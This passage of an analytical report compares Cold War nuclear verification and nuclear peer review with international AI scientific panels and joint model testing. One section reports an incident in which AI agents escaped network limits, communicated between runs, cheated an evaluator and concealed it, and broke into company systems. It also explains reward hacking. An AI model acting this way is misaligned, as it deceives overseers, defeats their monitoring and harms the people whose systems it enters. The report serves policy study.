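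In 1977, American reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate the yields. As a result, some legal tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, and for most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also wrongly described the range of error as room to cheat. A 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600.

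The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration had some outside support from *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science* that argued remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification.

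The two governments settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet and American teams jointly measured one explosion at each country's test site. In Nevada on 17 August, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. For the Soviet explosion on 14 September, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site result. Two explosions are a small sample, but the seismic method had performed well against CORRTEX, which was supposed to replace it.

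The treaty's verification rules included both methods, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to ratification in December 1990. Agreeing on a method mattered because the dispute over verification had officially been holding up the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine think that dispute was largely a pretext. They were not neutral, since both favoured a complete ban and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, but they have good evidence. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because somebody has to drill a hole for it beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues considered this a virtue, since time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete ban. In addition, the agencies that judged whether a ban was verifiable opposed having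 one.

In 1986 the NRDC, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences put American seismologists less than 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. Within weeks the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to American tests above 1 kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues, two of whom helped to organise the project, credit it with reviving support in Congress for a complete ban. But Congress didn't legislate an end to testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

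### What can Pugwash take credit for?

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons unofficially. British Pugwash (2025) says the conferences influenced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and contributed to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The claim about the 1963 test ban treaty has a traceable basis. In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a conference in London suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". Within months the Soviet government proposed them in official talks. But the governments could not agree on how many to install, and the treaty they signed the next year included no monitoring system. Public fear of radioactive fallout is a simpler explanation for the treaty. In a presentation for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank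 von Hippel calls it an environmental measure rather than arms control.

The case that scientists' contacts helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is stronger. American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. A country facing them would build more missiles to overwhelm them, and in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened reply. This argument was new to many Soviet scientists. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, argued for missile defence at a conference in 1964, but later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year. He said so publicly in 1969, a month before arms talks with the United States began.

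A 2022 case study by Rani, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, follows the argument from there to the Soviet leadership. It finds strong evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds, and good reason to think that their minds would not have changed without the meetings. The evidence that the scientists changed their leaders' minds is much weaker. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev and others at the top, but almost no record survives of what they said. Soviet leaders wanted an arms agreement anyway, could have heard the same argument from American officials, and may have decided that missile defence would not work. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' advice was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it.

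Some of the surviving documents were written out of self-interest. In an internal Soviet assessment from 1972, quoted in a presentation at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that he was trying to justify continued government support. They also point out that governments and scientists influenced each other. The Chinese government, for example, controlled its delegation in pursuit of state interests. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the meetings' influence is hard to study because they were private. That privacy presumably also made it easier for participants to change their minds.

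Rani chose the case because it looked like one of the biggest successes, so even if Pugwash did make the deciding difference in 1972, we could infer little from that about unofficial dialogue in general.

### Securing nuclear material in Russia

The 1988 experiment was the first chance for scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories to work together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said its main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, more than any monitoring procedure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records similar views from other participants. Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992, which made him a very useful contact for the American scientists.

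After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, weak records of where they were, and little money to guard them. Formal cooperation between the governments moved slowly. In 1994 the US Department of Energy began letting its laboratories contract directly with Russian institutes. American and Russian specialists installed locks, fences and radiation detectors at exits, and set up instruments and computer systems to track the material.

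The effect is easier to trace here than at Pugwash because the scientists were improving security themselves instead of trying to persuade a government to do it. Nobody knows how many thefts they prevented. The programme depended on American money and on a Russian government that needed it. Russia later recovered financially and became less willing to admit foreigners to sensitive sites. In 2013 it let the main agreement covering the work expire. In December 2014, months after annexing Crimea, it told the United States that it would end most of the remaining joint security work. The laboratories had been on good terms for twenty years, but this was not enough to keep the programme going after relations between the governments broke down.

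### Reactor operators who inspect each other

The closest nuclear parallel to AI developers is the American nuclear utilities. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all of them. The effect was partly financial, because under American law reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant once the first layer of insurance runs out.

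INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site works and going through its data, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes. The team's report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and the plant's managers say in a written reply what they will do. Between visits, INPO collects data on equipment, power output and incidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), a company can use these data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

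INPO also gives each plant an overall rating, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. It does not publish the ratings, but it discloses them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know its rating and could end up paying for an accident there. The ratings also affect premiums at the utilities' jointly owned insurer. The commentator Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was "the key to the success of INPO".

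American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. INPO was not the only possible cause of this improvement. The federal regulator tightened its rules after the accident, larger companies bought up reactors and standardised how they ran them, some of the worst plants closed, and competitive electricity markets rewarded plants for staying online. Time in operation is also an indirect measure of safety. Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* quotes a report that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began. Major accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence, and there has been at least one serious near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

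Critics object that secrecy shields weak operators. People who live near a plant cannot find out its INPO rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. INPO's defenders reply that plant staff would be less candid if their admissions became public. Both sides can cite the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had pressed its owner to improve for years without much success, and in 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing criticism of its management, and the two top executives soon left, so private pressure could evidently remove executives, though in this case only after a public shutdown.

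The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to other countries in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It has less leverage than INPO because its members answer to many regulators and do not share an insurer. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO later made its reviews more frequent and widened them to cover emergency preparedness and plant design.

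INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several reactor startups are reluctant to join.

Peer review has a different purpose from the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check that none of it has gone into weapons. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras. If the figures are inconsistent, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency relies on scientific research for its instruments, but its inspectors check whether a government is telling the truth, while an INPO team helps a plant run better and can usually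 assume that the plant wants the same thing.

### What carries over to AI

The work of the Group of Scientific Experts is a good argument for developing tests before governments agree on what to do with the results. AI evaluators could also calibrate their methods, as seismologists did. Estimates of explosive yield became much better once scientists could compare them with explosions of known size. Similarly, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and then check whether an evaluator finds it.

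Foreign seismic stations could detect a large nuclear explosion without the testing country's consent, much as governments could measure the ozone layer without DuPont's consent. AI evaluators need the developer's permission, so they are more like the on-site teams of 1988, which had to wait until relations between the American and Soviet governments improved.

Those governments also owned the bombs and the test sites, and could order their laboratories to admit foreign scientists. Most advanced AI, however, is controlled by private companies. Private control can make cooperation easier, since a developer can invite evaluators in without waiting for a treaty. But an agreement between governments may not change much unless they can require the companies to take part.

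INPO shows that rival companies can accept harsh criticism from one another, but a similar body for AI would lack the support INPO had. A regulator that could close plants stood behind INPO, and its members shared the cost of accidents. Most members also had local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company might gain business from a rival's accident. They still have some common interest, because a bad enough accident could bring strict regulation for all of them.

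The nuclear scientists also had agreed units, so the 1974 treaty could set a limit in kilotons and both sides knew what would count as a violation. Yet even with a common unit and much of the same data, the seismologists of 1959 disagreed along national lines. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of danger, which gives them more room to interpret ambiguous results in ways that suit their employers. It also lets opponents of a limit on AI demand more precision than any existing test provides.

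## How are the international scientific panels on AI built, and what have they produced?

A panel that reviews published research does not need access to developers' models, so governments can set one up without their cooperation. Two such bodies now cover advanced AI. Independent experts have written the Safety Report since 2024, and the UN Panel began work in March 2026. Both borrow from the climate panel, but neither asks governments to approve its text.

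### Three proposals for a panel

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an "International Panel on AI Safety". Suleyman then led the AI company Inflection, and Schmidt had earlier led Google. Like the climate panel, theirs would report regularly on what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what risks followed. It would do no research of its own and make no policy proposals. Computer scientists would run it, rather than diplomats or political appointees. Suleyman and Schmidt expected it to be cheap and hoped companies would start reporting to it before any law required them to.

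This plan left out the government approval that makes the climate panel's conclusions hard for governments to disown. A panel run entirely by scientists would work faster, but ministers would have less reason to feel bound by its findings.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes dividing the work between two bodies to get both advantages. The UN would lead a broad assessment of AI involving all its member states, while a separate group of independent scientists would report every year on only the risks of the most advanced systems. The two bodies would stay in contact. But they would compete for the few people qualified to do this work, and if their reports conflicted, each government could cite the one it preferred.

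Bommasani's October 2025 proposal would have NeurIPS establish what AI researchers agree on, without government involvement, because nobody currently has that job. It would begin with small pilots. The conference meets every year, which suits the pace of the technology, and its standing among researchers does not depend on any government. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing to climate science, where agreement also had to be built. But NeurIPS draws mainly machine-learning researchers, who have no special knowledge of labour markets or law. It is also partly funded by corporate sponsors, including some AI developers, whereas a UN assessment depends on what member states and donors are willing to give.

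Governments ended up with two bodies close to those that Pouget, Dennis and colleagues described, though the UN body has been quicker than the researchers might have expected.

### The Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report as host of the Bletchley summit and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. Outside reviewers also comment, and for the 2026 edition they included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and from organisations such as the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation. The developers can therefore correct errors about their own models, but they don't control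 the final text.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. The full edition covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them, but made no policy recommendations. It described some harms as well established, including scams, sexual imagery made without consent, and biased or unreliable output. It found growing but less settled evidence of other risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also found that all existing techniques for reducing these risks had serious limits.

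The writers also recorded their disagreements. On loss of control, where no one can direct or stop an AI system, some experts considered the scenario implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This description leaves out how many experts held each view and what evidence would change their minds.

The first edition was partly out of date on the day it appeared. After the writers had finished, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had far exceeded earlier results on several hard tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it. The team responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities, which were due in large part to training models to reason step by step. The November update covered safeguards and reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the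 risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as before.

The February 2026 edition involved more than 100 experts and focused on risks from the most capable systems. It reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. When a moderator at India's AI summit asked what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These systems can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight, and five months later OpenAI's agents had done most of these things.

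### How the UN Panel came about

The UN Panel grew out of a recommendation by an earlier advisory body to the Secretary-General. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, that body spent nearly a year examining the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a scientific basis.

Governments then argued over how closely the new panel should be tied to them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the talks for the Council on Foreign Relations. His side wanted governments to have a light administrative link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete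 for donors and for authority over AI.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page resolution, sets up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends all 40 after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members review existing research and write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write thematic briefs when they see a need.

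| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair's team recruits writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except for military uses |
| Speed | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with briefs in between |
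| Approval by governments | None; advisers comment on drafts | None |
| Money | British government support | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

The UN Panel reads the exclusion of military AI as also covering malicious uses of chemistry and biology, to the extent that they concern the military domain. AI help with biological weapons is one of the main subjects of the Safety Report, so the Panel could not simply replace that report.

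### The vote and the American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote. The Secretary-General then chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by his technology office and two UN agencies. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and the Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no position.

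The American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" important technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States also considered the selection of members "non-transparent" and would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

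The complaint about regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the Panel no power over anyone and does not let it prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is more reasonable, because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole and outsiders had little way of knowing why these 40 were chosen over the other candidates. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list anyway, as did China and Russia. The Panel's two American members are university researchers and do not represent their government.

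The vote does not stop the Panel from working, but it makes it harder to turn shared facts into rules, because most of the leading developers are American and their government has said in advance that it does not regard the Panel as a proper source of facts. Outside the UN, the United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, as Bengio confirmed when it came out.

### How independent is it?

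The UN Panel can report every year because its reports don't need government approval. Approving them line by line would take up much of the year. But without that approval, a negotiator who dislikes a finding can dispute it freely.

In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that outsiders could not tell whether governments filtered the Panel's work. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. On direct filtering, the Panel stated fairly clearly that it had full discretion over the content, and the UN said in September that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. But governments can influence the Panel in other ways. They appoint its members, hear from its co-chairs up to twice a year and provide most of its donations, and the Panel has told them it is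 ready to take on new tasks from them. The Assembly can also reconsider the whole arrangement when it reviews its digital agreement, the Global Digital Compact, at the session that begins in 2027, and the Panel might not survive if it has angered many governments by then.

Independence from industry is harder to judge. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Four of 40 members can't dictate a report, and industry engineers were useful on the ozone panel. It is less clear who else on the UN Panel could contradict these four when a question depends on what happens inside a developer.

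Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but Tucker and colleagues could find no published declarations. They compare how three other bodies handle disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to follow the most open of these practices and to set rules for when a member must step aside. Both recommendations seem right, particularly for members who work for the companies under discussion.

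The same critics object that the Panel names its donors but does not disclose the amounts or conditions of their donations. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The critics also want the Panel to be more firmly separated from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat and has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give the office this role and had wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The Panel has some protection because the staff who help with drafting answer to its members on content. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is evidence that a donor or an official has changed a finding.

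The resolution also left out the rules of procedure. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides how authors prepare reports and resolve disputes. Governments could not agree on such rules for AI, Oweke writes, so they passed a vague text and left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rest. This gave the Panel unusual freedom, but its 40 members, who mostly meet online, had to invent their procedures while writing their first report. At the February vote, the British representative asked the Panel to agree on how it would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what it decided. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for this in July, though it is probably the easiest of the criticisms to fix.

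### The preliminary report

The Panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It had about three months to write its first report, and in that time it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations (2026) presented the July report as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027, with wider consultation with outside experts to follow. The July report therefore received much less review than a climate assessment does.

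The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Once every leading model passes a test, it can no longer be used to rank them. The answers may also have been in the models' training data.

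The Panel's most important finding for governance is that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers face independent assessment, but the Panel writes that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also describes measures that would help, such as giving trusted evaluators deeper access to a model's inner workings and tracking how the model behaves after release.

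Much of the report deals with inequality between countries, which the Safety Report covers in less depth. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world shared 10%. Some 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. This inequality is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A model that passes its tests in English may still be unsafe in another language.

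Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel prioritized frontier systems and catastrophic risk and covered everyday harms in much less depth. The report only partly supports this objection. Two of its eight main findings concern fast-growing capabilities and autonomous agents, while the others cover concentration, unequal access, the conditions that make AI useful, misinformation and human rights. The co-chairs' public statements did dwell on catastrophe, which may have shaped the critics' impression. The critics have a stronger case that the Panel never explained how it chose or ranked its topics.

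They also accuse it of smoothing over disagreement. Its mandate is to document disputes as well as consensus, but the members affirm only a "broad" agreement and do not say who dissented from what. The report does set conflicting studies side by side. In one, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be so, but the American figure is only for young workers, and differences in the studies' samples and methods might explain part of the gap. A clear grading of confidence, as in the climate reports, would have helped the reader here.

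The UN report should not be read as independent confirmation of the Safety Report, because Bengio leads both bodies and the UN Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several key points, including the one about developers' private knowledge. A warning that appears in both reports may come from a single review of the evidence.

### An argument about a definition

The UN Panel's report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording is a political choice that looks neutral. He traces it back to the OECD's 2019 definition, which referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems designed to operate with some autonomy. The OECD's 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed", but the UN Panel removed it, along with any mention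 of objectives. In his view, a reader of the new definition would not learn that anybody builds these systems or profits from them. He raises the same objection to the claim that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. He argues that companies trained the models in a way that strengthened the habit, and that executives released them.

The criticism matters in practice because governments without their own AI experts may well copy the Panel's language into law. The Panel could mention developers in its definition without losing anything. But Salvaggio goes too far when he writes that the people responsible are effectively absent from the report. The Panel says that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and he quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. He is also wrong that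 the Panel ignores the limits of benchmarks, since it lists several limits.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* instead criticizes the Panel for identifying the concentration of computing power, data and talent without recommending reforms to redistribute them. The resolution allows the Panel to describe options, which it does, but not to prescribe reforms, so governments will have to judge the power of large developers themselves.

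### What the Geneva meeting did with the report

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting at which the Panel presents its findings. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled an hour in plenary for the Panel on the first morning, right after the opening ceremony. In *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a roundup for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 王 and 陈 (2026) write that the Panel's report became an important reference for the discussions. Song Haitao, one of the Panel's two Chinese members, presented the part on governance. He said that countries in the global South generally lacked the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and set standards, and he recommended open-source AI to help them meet local needs.

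CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The formal outcome was a summary by the meeting's two chairs. Its recurring themes included the divide between countries, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. These themes overlap with the Panel's findings, but many governments also came to Geneva with the same priorities, so the overlap is weak evidence of the Panel's influence.

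The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be somewhat harder because its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, so the meeting will be a better test of whether governments use the Panel's work when they have to settle on a text.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first thematic brief covers a single event, which took place between May and July 2026 while OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agents got around the limits on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual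 steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It explains how training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Developers reward a model for scoring well on a task, and the model may learn to score well by exploiting a loophole, which researchers call reward hacking. It may even learn to interfere with the scoring. More capable models are better at finding loopholes and at concealing what they have done.

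In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio describes the event as the meeting of three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel's immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It also raises a graver possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did, in which case better network security would not be enough. The members do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but they say that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones.

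The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations. It also argues that international collaboration is useful whatever one believes about catastrophe, because no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and each learns more if they all share what they see.

The Panel published the brief about two months after the events it describes, which is very fast for an international scientific body. It timed the release for the week when world leaders gather in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. Oweke had warned in June that briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version", to be replaced as corrections came in. Accepting less scrutiny in exchange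 for speed is defensible when an incident is so recent, though early readers may never see the corrections. The Panel also had to rely heavily on what the two companies chose to disclose, which more review would not have changed.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the brief's whole approach. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. They argue that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces no limits, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They think calling this misalignment makes a company's failure look like a technical mystery. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as the claim that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. The Panel had stated that words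 like "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds, but "willingly" seems to go beyond that.

The two accounts are more compatible than the critics acknowledge. The Panel itself attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, evaluation and access. Even if a company is at fault for running a dangerous test carelessly, its engineers need to know why the agents hid their activity, because a monitoring system that misses concealment will fail whether or not the agents have anything like intentions.

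The critics and the Panel disagree about the remedy. The critics think legal liability for corporate misbehaviour already justifies action and does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe. The Panel answers that liability is useful but hard to apply to advanced AI, because courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and the losses might be more than one company could pay. Courts would need technical investigation like METR's to settle those two questions, so the critics' remedy depends partly on the Panel's kind of evidence.

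In July the Panel listed subjects for further briefs, including the environment, child safety, and how well existing AI governance instruments work. The last would be the most directly relevant to developers. The Panel has already catalogued corporate, national and international instruments, and it found little evidence of what any of them achieve.

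## What happens when several countries test the same AI model?

AI safety institutes can run their own tests, whereas the scientific panels must rely on evidence from others. Since 2024, several institutes have tested the same models and compared their findings, partly to learn how far they are from producing results that one government could accept from another.

### Ten members and a change of name

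In May 2024 ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The signatories also intended to make their technical methods compatible and, where appropriate, to exchange information about models' capabilities and risks. The Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it did not sign in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the EU.

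In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development as its four priorities. Guidance was to cover shared ways of interpreting tests, the step between a score and a decision. The members qualified all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

The Network had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as more a gathering of institutes than an institution. They also foresaw two obstacles to sharing test results. Companies might refuse voluntary access if their results would go to other governments, and governments might hesitate to reveal findings that bear on national security, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks.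 The joint exercises have mostly avoided both problems by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, CAISI, lists its aims for the Network in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". The new name probably changed the joint testing very little, because the exercises had always been about measurement.

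### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose public benchmarks, including two on which leading models already scored close to the maximum. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

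One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore's score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how long they let the model's answers run and how their software extracted the final answer from the text. If a limit cuts the model off in mid-calculation, or the software misses a correct answer, a problem the model can solve counts as a failure. Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

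The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, produced a gap that debugging could not remove. The model answers questions about a passage, and some of the questions have no answer in the text. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave. The teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
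|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Suppose this had been a test of a dangerous ability, and a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80. The model would have needed those safeguards based on the American institute's score, but not on the British or Singaporean scores, so the developer would have had a good reason to prefer testing in London or Singapore. The published margins of error would not have revealed the problem, because they cover only random variation within one team's method. The largest is 0.4 points, while the British and American scores are 9.4 points apart. More test questions would not have closed that gap, just as more readings could not have corrected the seismologists' Nevada formula for explosions elsewhere.

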